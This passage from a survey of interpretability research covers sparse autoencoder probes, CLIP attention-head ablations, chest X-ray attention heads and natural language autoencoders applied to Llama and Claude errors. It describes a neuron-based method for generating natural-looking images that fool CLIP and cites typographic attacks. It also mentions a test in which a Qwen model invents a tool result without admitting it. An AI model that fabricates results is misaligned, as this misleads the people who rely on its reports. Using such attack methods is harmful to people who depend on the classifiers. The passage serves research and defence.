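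SAE features can also be brittle. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On French translations, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried a repair similar to SHIFT. They had a language model rank the features by relevance, then removed the lowest-ranked ones. On two of three tasks, this raised the AUC on altered data by 0.02 and 0.05, far less than it had fallen. Spurious features were therefore not the main reason these probes failed. The features that matched the task often stopped working when the text changed, and removing other features can't fix that.

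The study found faults in two datasets by looking at SAE features. In a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, one feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 but was active mostly on punctuation. The machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space. In CoLA, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature that seemed to detect bad grammar was active on many sentences labelled correct. Three language models then labelled 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority label differed from the original for 25% of them.

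Ordinary probes led to the same discoveries. A logistic regression for the ChatGPT task also responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it on general text, and one for CoLA flagged many of the same sentences. But on the CoLA examples whose labels the language models rejected, the SAE feature agreed with the corrected label much more often than logistic regression did. That may be useful for cleaning datasets, though the corrections depend on the language models being right.

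Kantamneni and colleagues still see possible uses for SAEs. They point out that an ordinary probe gives one direction that may mix several cues, while an SAE probe can separate them, and that public tools for reading SAE features already exist. Their comparison is also less relevant to SHIFT, because they tested which method predicts labels best, whereas repairing a biased classifier requires knowing which parts of its signal to remove. A probe trained on the biased biographies would learn gender again.

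*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool meant to help with that search. For each SAE feature, the tool collects the texts that activate it and counts how often the classifier mislabels them. Users can then see, for example, which features are most often present when a science article is misclassified as business, though this correlation doesn't show that the features cause the error.

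Kerrigan and colleagues had five doctoral students each spend half an hour using the tool on a news article classifier. The students found the rankings helpful, but some doubted the quality of the SAE because they could not interpret certain features or reproduce their behaviour. The tool showed only short snippets, so the students sometimes could not tell whether the classifier or the label was wrong. The pilot did not test whether the tool helped them find more errors than they would have found by reading the misclassified articles directly.

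### When a feature follows the wording

SHIFT depends on people interpreting features correctly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this for features that supposedly represent reasoning. Researchers usually find such features by comparing step-by-step reasoning with other text. But reasoning text also contains more words like "wait" and "therefore", so the comparison would also pick out a feature that only detects those words.

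The team took the 100 features whose activation differed most between text with and without reasoning, and inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45 and 90% of the features. For the rest, a language model wrote text that activated the feature without containing any reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning so that the feature stopped activating. No feature met all their criteria for tracking reasoning itself.

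Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose that the activation on reasoning text is

$$h = a v_1 + b g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a fixed cue such as "wait", and $g$ is a random vector of length about 1 spread over $k-1$ other directions, which stands for the many ways of expressing the same reasoning. An SAE that favours few active features chooses its feature values $z$ to minimise

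$$\|h - Wz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

If the columns of $W$ are these $k$ directions, all at right angles, the solution shrinks every coordinate of $h$ towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets those smaller than that to zero. For example, with the invented values $a = b = 1$, 100 directions for the reasoning and $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The reasoning coordinates are typically about 0.1 in size, so the threshold of 0.2 removes about 95% of them and leaves only about 1% of the reasoning's squared length. The SAE now represents almost only the cue, even though the two parts started out equally large.

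The model is deliberately simple, and a real SAE might learn a feature for the reasoning as a whole if the reasoning has a stable direction of its own. The definition of a reasoning feature is also strict, so these tests would not detect reasoning that might be spread over many features, none of which would pass alone.

A bias towards fixed wording partly helps in finding spurious cues, because an SAE should represent gendered pronouns and academic phrases well. The bias is a greater risk for the features that SHIFT keeps. The feature for "RN" and "nurse" may respond to those words rather than to the profession, so the repaired classifier could still misjudge a nurse whose biography never uses them. The balanced test set might not reveal this, because it varies gender but not the vocabulary of the biographies.

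## Vision transformers that read the background: CLIP and chest X-rays

An image classifier can rely on the scenery behind an object, much as the biography classifier relied on the word "she". A background is harder to remove than a word, so some researchers look for the attention heads that pass information about the background to the model's output.

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats them like the tokens of a text. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The model turns each patch into a vector and adds information about the patch's position. It also uses one extra vector, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image. Attention heads copy information from the patches to the class token, whose final state serves as the output.

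CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2021, pairs an image encoder with a text encoder that produces vectors in the same space. Training on captioned images moves each image's vector closer to that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP encodes a description of each class, such as "An image of a heron", and picks the class whose description vector has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's vector.

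In 2021, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues found neurons in an earlier CLIP model that responded both to a thing and to its written name. This explained why a paper label stuck to an object could change the model's answer.

### Describing attention heads in words

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split CLIP's output into the contributions of single heads. This works because the output is a sum, as in GPT-2 small. Head $h$ in layer $l$ contributes

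$$c_{l,h} = P \sum_i \alpha_i\, W z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the vector of patch $i$, $\alpha_i$ is the attention that the class token gives it, $W$ is the head's own weight matrix, and $P$ projects the result into the space that images and texts share. The dot product of $c_{l,h}$ with the vector of a text measures how far the head moves the image towards that text. This is logit attribution with text vectors in place of the unembedding vectors, and it also counts direct contributions only.

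Most of the direct contributions come from the last four attention layers. In ViT-L, one of three CLIP models the team studied, replacing the direct contributions of all MLPs with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. (ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.) The team therefore concentrated on the 64 heads in the last four layers.

To label a head, they ran many images through the model and recorded the head's contribution to each. They also had ChatGPT write 3,498 short image descriptions. Their algorithm, TextSpan, picks the description whose direction captures the most variation in the head's contributions, removes that direction from the data, and repeats. With 60 descriptions per head, and everything outside these heads held at its average, the model still scored 72.8% on ImageNet.

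Some of the resulting lists have an obvious theme. The list for head 11 in layer 21 begins with descriptions of photographs from the Arizona desert, Alberta and Rio de Janeiro. Another head's list consists of shapes, and a third's consists of numbers of people or objects. But the top five descriptions for head 10 in layer 20 are a bowl, a bottle, "Nostalgic pathways", a laptop and an ocean view. The method can only choose from descriptions in the pool, and the team had asked ChatGPT for more examples of themes they had already noticed, such as colours and letters. This may make those themes look more prominent than they are.

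### Removing the location heads

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the labels on Waterbirds, a dataset that places photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land. They read the descriptions, marked the heads whose descriptions related to location, and replaced those heads' direct contributions with averages. For comparison, they ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times, and reported the best result.

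The usual measure is accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The last two columns of the table show how much the background matters by giving the difference in accuracy between a bird's usual background and the other one, averaged over the two kinds of bird.

| Model | Worst group before | Best of five random ablations | Location heads ablated | Background gap before (points) | Background gap after (points) |
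|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% | 36.6 | 17.9 |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% | 37.0 | 18.2 |
| ViT-H | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% | 29.0 | 14.6 |

The gain in worst-group accuracy ranges from 6 to 25 points, but the background gap falls by about half in every model. ViT-H gains least because it also tends to classify birds as landbirds whatever the background, which removing location heads can't correct. Even on water, it recognised only 69.8% of waterbirds. In ViT-L, the worst group was landbirds on water, and accuracy on the other three groups stayed within about a point or improved.

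The repair requires no training and no labelled bird images, but someone has to know that the background is the problem. It also leaves half of the gap. The remaining half may come from heads with less obvious labels, or from information about the background that reaches the output indirectly.

Removing whole heads is also coarse, and later work edits smaller units. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) search for the connections between components that matter when text in an image misleads CLIP. For each component that these connections link, they compute the average difference between its activations on attacked and clean images. When a new activation points in that direction, they subtract that part of it. They report that this defends CLIP against these typographic attacks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) instead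 uses SAE features, which human raters found easier to interpret than neurons at every layer. It describes editing these features to reduce spurious correlations in ImageNet classifiers.

### Misleading images from shared neurons

The head decomposition says little about the MLP neurons, since their direct contributions are close to constant. Ablating neurons is not very informative either, because others make up for the loss. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, therefore measured an intermediate quantity, the effect that a neuron has on the output through later attention heads. For neuron $n$ in layer $l$ this is

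$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{l'>l}\sum_h\sum_i \big(p_i\, a_i^{l',h}\big)\,\big(P\,W^{l',h}\, w_n\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the neuron's activation at patch $i$, $a_i^{l',h}$ is the attention that a later head gives that patch, and $w_n$ is the vector that the neuron writes to the residual stream. The second bracket does not depend on the image.

Replacing these effects with their averages for all neurons in layer 9 of ViT-B-32 cut ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%, while ordinary ablation of the same neurons left it at 52.3%. Each neuron had a sizeable effect on fewer than 2% of images, and a single direction described that effect well.

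The team then approximated each neuron's direction as a sum of a few text vectors, chosen from 30,000 common words. Many neurons mixed concepts, as expected under superposition. The words for one neuron include "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet".

These lists suggested a way to fool CLIP. To make it mistake a dog for a deer, the program selects the 100 neurons whose directions best match the difference between the two class vectors. It ranks words by

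$$w_j = \sum_{n} \gamma_{j,n}\,(v \cdot r_n),$$

where $v$ is the difference between the class vectors, $r_n$ is the neuron's direction, and $\gamma_{j,n}$ is the weight of word $j$ in the neuron's list. A language model then writes scenes that combine a dog with some of the 25 highest-ranked words and leave out anything related to deer. An image generator turns these into pictures. The researchers removed pictures that showed a deer or no dog.

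The table gives the average number of pictures out of 100 that CLIP misclassified when choosing between the two classes. The comparison methods use words whose text vectors are most similar to $v$, neurons described by their total effect, or random neurons.

| True class → CLIP's answer | Second-order effects | Similar words | Total effects | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog → deer | 22.7 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
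| bird → frog | 8.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| ship → automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| horse → automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

Except for the dogs, at most 8 of 100 pictures fooled the model. The method did better than every alternative on all five pairs, although its lead on birds is uncertain because the result varied widely over three repetitions. Unlike gradient attacks, it produces ordinary-looking scenes and identifies the objects that cause the errors, so a developer could collect similar photographs for testing or retraining. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest retraining on such images but have not tried it.

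It is less clear that accidental sharing of neurons explains the errors. A word may share a neuron with "deer" because the model had to store two unrelated concepts together, or because the things they describe often appear in the same photographs. In the second case, the attack exploits a learned background cue, as in Waterbirds. Heatmaps show that the added objects contribute most to the wrong answer, which fits both explanations. Gandelsman and colleagues did not ablate the selected neurons on the misleading pictures to see whether CLIP then classified them correctly. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) offers a finer unit for such a test, the pairing of a neuron with a later attention head. In a convolutional version of CLIP, Bu and Gandelsman found that only a small share of these pairs contribute significantly to the output.

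### A head that looks at the corner of an X-ray

Background cues can do more harm in medicine. Earlier studies found that classifiers for COVID-19 and pneumonia had learned to pick up signs of which hospital took an X-ray, so their accuracy can drop at a new hospital. Muhumuza and Kalenzi looked for attention heads that might carry such a cue in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026). Their study is a preprint, whereas Gandelsman and colleagues presented their first CLIP paper at ICLR, a peer-reviewed conference.

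The study began with ViT-Base/16, a vision transformer trained on ordinary photographs, and 200 chest X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection. It compared all 144 heads by how strongly each concentrates its attention on one patch. Head 10 in layer 8 scored 0.346, and the next highest scored 0.124. On the first X-ray examined, the patch that head 10 focused on contained lettering in the image's top left corner.

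They then divided the head's average attention to the nine patches in that corner by its average attention to the centre of the image, and called an image "spurious" if the ratio exceeded 2. The ratio exceeded 2 for 123 of the 200 images (62%), and for 79% of another 200 X-rays from a different collection. Similar searches in two other vision transformers found heads with rates of 80% and 88% on the first collection.

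Some of the supporting statistics are weaker than they look. Muhumuza and Kalenzi stress that the two groups' ratios don't overlap, but they formed the groups using that ratio. The average ratio of 57.5 among the spurious images also exaggerates the effect, because the ratio becomes very large when attention to the lungs is close to zero. Average attention per corner patch was 0.0164 in these images, compared with 0.0051 if the head spread its attention evenly. The head therefore gave the corner about 15% of its attention on average, well below the 34.6% it gave to a single patch on the first X-ray.

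To test whether the lettering draws the head's attention, they filled in the corner with artificial tissue texture. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the spurious images and stayed the same in the others. This shows that something in the corner draws attention, but it may not be the lettering, because filling in the corner removes everything there. Attention also has to add up to one, so any drop in the corner must raise it elsewhere.

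Other results suggest that the head responds to contrast rather than text. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi covered the corner with a plain grey square, the head attended to it even more. The spurious images had more contrast in the corner but no more edges, although lettering consists largely of edges. Muhumuza and Kalenzi also call the head a "corner-contrast detector", which fits the evidence better than "annotation-reader".

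The ablation results are the most important. In a five-class X-ray classifier based on the same architecture, switching off the head changed 5.0% of predictions (4.9% for spurious images and 5.2% for the rest, p = 0.340). In a second classifier, it changed only one of 200 predictions. Muhumuza and Kalenzi then switched off two more heads in the first classifier, which changed 9.8% of predictions for spurious images and 11.7% for the others (p = 0.532).

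Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the signal is spread redundantly over many components and that behavioural testing can't find it. But the same result would follow if the classifiers did not use the information this head picks up. The two extra heads don't rule this out, because they were picked for having focused attention and neither is shown to attend to lettering. Muhumuza and Kalenzi also did not run the most direct behavioural test, which is to fill in the corner and check whether the diagnosis changes.

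They also trained the photograph model further on 200 X-rays, and 121 of the 123 spurious images were still spurious afterwards. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning preserves or reinforces the shortcut. However, the head already attended to the corner before the model was trained on any diagnoses, so it could not have learned by then that hospital marks predict disease. Such a short training run may have left the head unchanged.

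### What it takes to call a head spurious

Two studies of language models show how easy it is to misdescribe what an attention head does. Their models and tasks are different, so the findings apply to CLIP and chest X-rays only by analogy.

*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) examined a method for finding heads responsible for social bias. A chat model answers questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. Answers that pick a group count as unfair, and answers that decline to pick count as fair. The method then looks for heads that contribute more to unfair answers. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the head scores correlated at −0.95 with scores based only on answer length, so the heads seemed to track length.

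Alam ruled this out with an experiment that asked the same questions with instructions to answer briefly or at length. Among the brief answers, length explained only 1% of the variation in the scores. But the unfair answers were almost exactly those that named a group, so the scores could reflect unfairness or just the presence of a word like "women". Alam calls this problem non-identifiability. Several descriptions of the head fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind cannot show which is correct.

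Ablating the heads did not make either model fairer. In one case the rate of unfair answers seemed to fall by 12.7 points, but 31% of the answers had become impossible to classify. Ablating random sets of heads from the same layers gave Qwen rates from 64% to 100%, compared with 76% without ablation, so comparing against a single random set is not very informative. Alam recommends using at least ten such sets, checking for damaged output, and running an experiment that separates the suspected cue from other possible cues.

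The Waterbirds result holds up fairly well against these demands. The dataset is designed to separate bird from background, and Gandelsman and colleagues chose the heads by their descriptions rather than by their effect on bird classification. Damaged output can't explain the gain, since ViT-L's overall accuracy rose from 73.1% to 84.2%. If the location heads were no better than random ones, they would beat all five random sets one time in six. Treating the models as independent, this would happen in all three about once in 216 times.

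The random heads are the weak point of this comparison because Gandelsman and colleagues do not say whether they drew them from the last four layers, where ablation has the most effect. If many came from earlier layers, they were too easy a baseline to beat. Testing random sets of heads from the last four layers would settle this.

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) adds a stricter test by distinguishing four findings about a head: ablating it damages a task, a probe can read the task from it, restoring its activation repairs the damage, and moving its activation to another prompt carries the task along. In Qwen, the first three held for one head used for time calculations. Moving its activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21. But an activation from another subtraction prompt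 raised it by 1.34, so the head had carried over general context rather than the instruction to add.

None of the heads that Quirke tested in three language models passed the fourth test cleanly. This does not prove that no head could, because Quirke only showed that the method detects a transferable state in easier settings.

The equivalent test for CLIP would be to take the location heads' output from a picture with a land background and insert it while CLIP processes a picture of a bird on water. If the heads carry background information, CLIP's answer should shift towards "landbird", and it should shift less when the inserted output comes from another water scene. Nobody has reported this test for the Waterbirds heads. The evidence so far supports the claim that these heads pass on background information that affects CLIP's answer, but not that they encode only location.

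The attack built from neurons depends less on naming components correctly, because it predicts results on new images better than the comparison methods do. Its success rates therefore remain valid, although whether shared neurons explain them is still an open question.

The X-ray head meets the fewest of these requirements. It often attends to a high-contrast corner in two collections of X-rays, but there is no evidence that any diagnosis depends on it. Muhumuza and Kalenzi propose comparing models trained on X-rays with and without the corner marks, which would show whether training on marked images teaches a model to use the marks. Filling in the corners of test images would show whether an existing classifier uses them.

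## Irrelevant associations in chat models: 9.8 against 9.11, and replies in the wrong language

In the experiments on biographies and birds, the researchers knew the misleading cue before they looked for it. With a chat model, people often see only an odd answer and don't know what caused it. Two investigations began with such answers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, answered that 9.8 is less than 9.11, and early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in Russian. In both cases, researchers used other language models to describe the model's internals in plain English, and the descriptions pointed to an association that should not have affected the answer.

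### A description for every neuron

In October 2024 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, released Monitor, an interface that shows which neurons influenced a chat model's answer, with a written description of each. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* how they produced the descriptions for all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

They ran the model on a large collection of chats and web pages and recorded the excerpts on which each neuron was most active. A language model read 10 to 20 of these excerpts and proposed a description, repeating this 25 times per neuron. To choose among the proposals, a second model used each description to predict the neuron's activation at each token in new excerpts. Each description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. For one neuron in the last layer, a description about technical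 documentation scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86.

The chosen descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions that people wrote for a sample of neurons. Describing the whole model cost roughly $21,000, or about $0.046 per neuron, and anyone can reuse the descriptions.

For a particular answer, Monitor next ranks the neurons by attribution, an estimate of how far the logit of a chosen output token would fall without each neuron. Gradients can supply this estimate, as they did for the features of the biography classifier. Monitor then clusters neurons with similar descriptions, so the user can look through a few groups instead of hundreds of neurons.

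Each description summarises the excerpts on which its neuron is most active, but Choi and colleagues note that neurons with high attribution are sometimes only moderately active, and the description may not cover such cases. A neuron labelled "Bible verses" could therefore be responding to something else in "9.8 or 9.11", such as two numbers separated by a punctuation mark.

### Bible verses, September 11 and gravity

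For the question about 9.8 and 9.11, the clusters concerned Bible verses, the September 11 attacks and gravity, which accelerates falling objects at 9.8 m/s². The first two might explain the error, because a model that treats the numbers as verses or dates would put 9.11 after 9.8. Transluce reported that ablating the Bible-verse neurons raised the model's accuracy on number comparisons by 21 percentage points.

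How strongly this supports the Bible explanation depends on what happens when other neurons are switched off. As with the bias heads, the fair comparison is with many random sets, here sets of neurons of the same size and similar attribution. This comparison is especially important for a question with two possible answers, because damaging a model that is usually wrong until it guesses will raise its accuracy to about 50%. A real repair should raise accuracy well above that, leave unchanged the comparisons the model already gets right, such as 9.8 against 9.7, and leave the model able to answer questions about the Bible.

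A commenter on *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' announcement, used Monitor in the same way on a different error. Llama answered zero when asked how many "rs" are in "berry". The active clusters concerned currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the commenter suppressed those neurons, Llama gave the right answer, two. This is a single prompt, and Llama could easily have answered "two" by chance. Testing the same suppression on words with one or three r's would show whether Llama had started to count.

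### The same error, repaired through attention

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, tested the same question in the same model and found that the error depends on the prompt's format. Llama gave the wrong answer when the prompt marked the question with "Q:" and the answer with "A:". It also did so in 95% or 100% of runs (Sandoval gives both figures) in Meta's official chat format. When the prompt was a plain sentence followed by "Answer:", Llama was always right. The numbers are the same in every version, so an association with the numbers alone can't explain the error. The association's influence would have to depend on the format. The study did not ablate the Bible-verse neurons, so it neither confirms nor refutes Transluce's result.

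Sandoval then copied the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from the plain prompt into the "Q:" prompt, and Llama answered correctly. Copying in the other direction produced the error. The same swap in layer 9 or 11 did not work, and copying whole layers turned the answer into gibberish.

Sandoval also tried four other pairs of numbers.

| Pair | Answer in the "Q:" format | Effect of the layer 10 repair |
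|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | wrong | corrected |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | right | not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | right | not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | right | not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | wrong | none |

If the order of Bible verses caused the error, Llama should also get 8.7 and 8.12 wrong, because verse 8:12 comes after 8:7, but it gets them right. This result also counts against a rival explanation. Sandoval cites Levy and Geva's finding that language models represent a number as a string of digits rather than by its value, but a model that wrongly compares 11 with 8 would presumably also compare 12 with 7. Both pairs that Llama gets wrong include a number ending in ".11", which may be a clue, but five pairs are too few to tell.

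Sandoval's more striking claims are hard to accept. The study reports that any eight even-numbered heads in layer 10 are enough for the repair, while no set of odd-numbered heads works. A head's number is just a label, and nothing in the architecture distinguishes even heads from odd ones. One chart also shows each even head fixing the error alone, which conflicts with a table that lists a success rate of zero for single heads. The 1,000 repetitions behind many of the figures add little at temperature 0, where answers should not vary.

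Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, and neither Transluce's experiment nor Sandoval's shows whether current models still make this mistake.

### Turning an activation into sentences

Monitor can only show themes for which some neuron already has a description. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead writes a new description for each activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Chalnev independently developed a similar method.

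An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer (AV), receives an activation $h$ in the place where it would normally receive the embedding of a word, and writes an explanation $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the activation reconstructor (AR), reads only this text and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the average squared error of the round trip:

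$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(h)} \left[\, \lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2 \,\right].$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the text as input and $h$ as the target. Gradients do not pass through a choice of words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning instead, with the reward $-\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2$. For the open models, the researchers sampled several explanations of the same activation and reinforced the ones that led to better reconstructions.

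They measure success as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 is perfect. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so between a fifth and two fifths of the variance is missing from the explanations.

The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. So they first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. A penalty during reinforcement learning then kept the wording from drifting too far.

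The two models could still have developed a private code that only looks like English. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relies on the ordinary meaning of the text.

### Why Claude replied in Russian

Anthropic first described the language problem in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered prompts written entirely in English in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In one example, the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who wrote at three in the morning that they were drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room.

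The explanations mentioned Russian before the message reached "vodka", its most obvious link to Russian. At "next", the explanation described the text as opening with Russian, and at "sitting", it described the message as broken English, probably translated from Russian. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

An SAE feature for Russia also became active at the word "next", which supports the verbalizer's explanations. This evidence is useful because the verbalizer started as a copy of an early version of Opus 4.6. If that version had already learned to infer that users might be Russian, the verbalizer might have added this inference to its explanations itself. An SAE applies a much simpler computation to the activation, so it is less likely to add information that the activation doesn't contain.

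The team then examined five conversations that ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the explanations mentioned each language. In all five, the language of the eventual reply came up persistently and long before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The verbalizer was therefore not bringing up foreign languages at random. However, the model may often guess a user's first language correctly and still reply in English. Comparing these conversations with similar messages that the model answered in English would show whether this representation distinguishes the failures.

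Because the model seemed so fixed on the user's "real" language, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that foreign prompts in the training data had been translated into English while the replies were left in the original language. They later found data that matched this description.

Such data would teach a model to look for traces of translation, since those traces predict the language of the reply. Suppose that one in 1,000 English prompts in training has a Russian reply, and that a certain turn of phrase is 200 times as common in those prompts as in the rest (these numbers are invented). After that phrase, the odds of a Russian reply are

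$$\frac{1}{999} \times 200 \approx 0.2,$$

or a probability of about 17%. A second, independent cue that is 20 times as common raises the odds to 4, or 80%. A few faint cues can therefore outweigh the fact that nearly all English prompts have English replies, and no single word such as "vodka" has to be present. For real users, the traces of translation are a spurious feature.

### Did the faulty data cause it?

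Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write only that the data supported their hypothesis. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement for general readers, makes the stronger claim that the data caused the behaviour. The direct test would be to retrain the model without those examples and see whether it stops switching languages. Neither text reports such a test, and the system card says the problem occurred in earlier versions but doesn't describe a fix.

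There is also no test of whether the internal representation of Russian causes the reply, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool that could provide one. They edit an explanation, run the original and the edited text through the reconstructor, and take the difference $\Delta$ between the two activations. They then add this difference to the model's own activation:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert},$$

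where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that would normally end in "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and the model switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half of the time. In another, a prompt asked for an odd number but stated that even numbers earn a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made the model choose odd numbers more often than a random change of the same kind did, though the original behaviour was hard to reproduce through Anthropic's public service.

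For the Russian replies, the edit would change "Russian" to "Spanish" in the explanation at an early word such as "sitting". If the model then replied in Spanish, the representation would be a cause of the language switch, not just a sign of it.

Researchers may not have needed activations to find the data. A simple language-detection program could have searched the training data for English prompts with Russian replies, though it would also have returned many legitimate examples, such as requests for translations into Russian. The explanations suggested that the prompts themselves were translations, which narrows the search and accounts for the model's attention to faint cues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that with a tool that answers questions about an activation, it is hard to think of the question that would have led to this discovery, and that the tool might answer yes without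 evidence if asked directly whether the user is Russian.

The same paper describes another odd behaviour traced to training data. Opus 4.6 would work out that the answer to a problem was 24 and then repeatedly write 48, apparently because it had memorised problems with wrong answers. In this case, the team suspected the data before they used an NLA, and its explanations helped them check that suspicion.

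### When explanations are wrong

NLA explanations often contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text did not mention. For the couplet about the rabbit, another quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that is not in the prompt. The rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

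Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract the checkable claims from each explanation and compare them with the text, to learn which claims to trust. General claims about the topic were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

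They therefore read explanations for themes, give more weight to repeated claims, check details against the original text and look for confirmation from another method. The Russian case satisfies all these rules. However, the rules depend on claims about the input, which anyone can check. It is still unclear whether they also work for claims about what the model believes or intends, which are the claims people most want such a tool for.

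The researchers also tested NLAs on five tasks in which they knew what information the activation should contain. Scores improved during training, though sometimes only a little. On one classification task, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. These tests compare one NLA with another and provide little evidence about whether the method beats simpler ones. A language model that could read the original text would do well on all five.

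Critics have focused on the training objective. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that an explanation can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that explanations from Chalnev's version of the method were enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but ordinary linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Identifying one item among 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information ($\log_2 1000 \approx 10$), which a rough topic and a few characteristic words can supply, whatever else the explanation contains.

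*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports the most worrying experiment, in which the initial training summaries for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, were replaced with entirely implausible statements. The resulting NLA reconstructed activations almost as accurately as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is true, and much of the plausibility of normal explanations may come from the summaries Claude wrote for the initial training. This result may not carry over fully to Opus 4.6, because larger models and longer training could give different results.

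A better test checks each claim separately. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) checks whether each claim is true of the activation and whether the verbalizer drew it from the activation. A lucky guess passes only the first check. For instance, a verbalizer might infer a sad message about drinking and guess that the user is Russian, even if the activation contains nothing about Russia. The champagne test doesn't rule this out, because it examines the model's reply and not the explanation. The SAE feature is better evidence against such a guess.

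*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on tasks with known answers. In one, researchers add one of 58 concepts to a model's activations, so they know what the NLA's explanation should mention. In another, a Qwen model has to look up a fact with a broken tool and invents a result without admitting it. A language model then checks whether the NLA's explanation refers to the result as fake. The researchers did not compare NLAs on this second task because the results varied too much with the random seed, which is a reason for caution about relying on an NLA to catch a model being dishonest.

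The computation required also limits where people can use the method. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, took 1.5 days on 16 high-end graphics processors. Describing each activation then takes about 500 tokens of text, so reading a 10,000-token conversation in full means generating 5 million tokens. Monitor's neuron descriptions only have to be written once and are quick to look up, but they are less specific. An NLA can describe the message as broken English translated from Russian, which no single neuron label is likely to do.

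### Switching off neurons or correcting data

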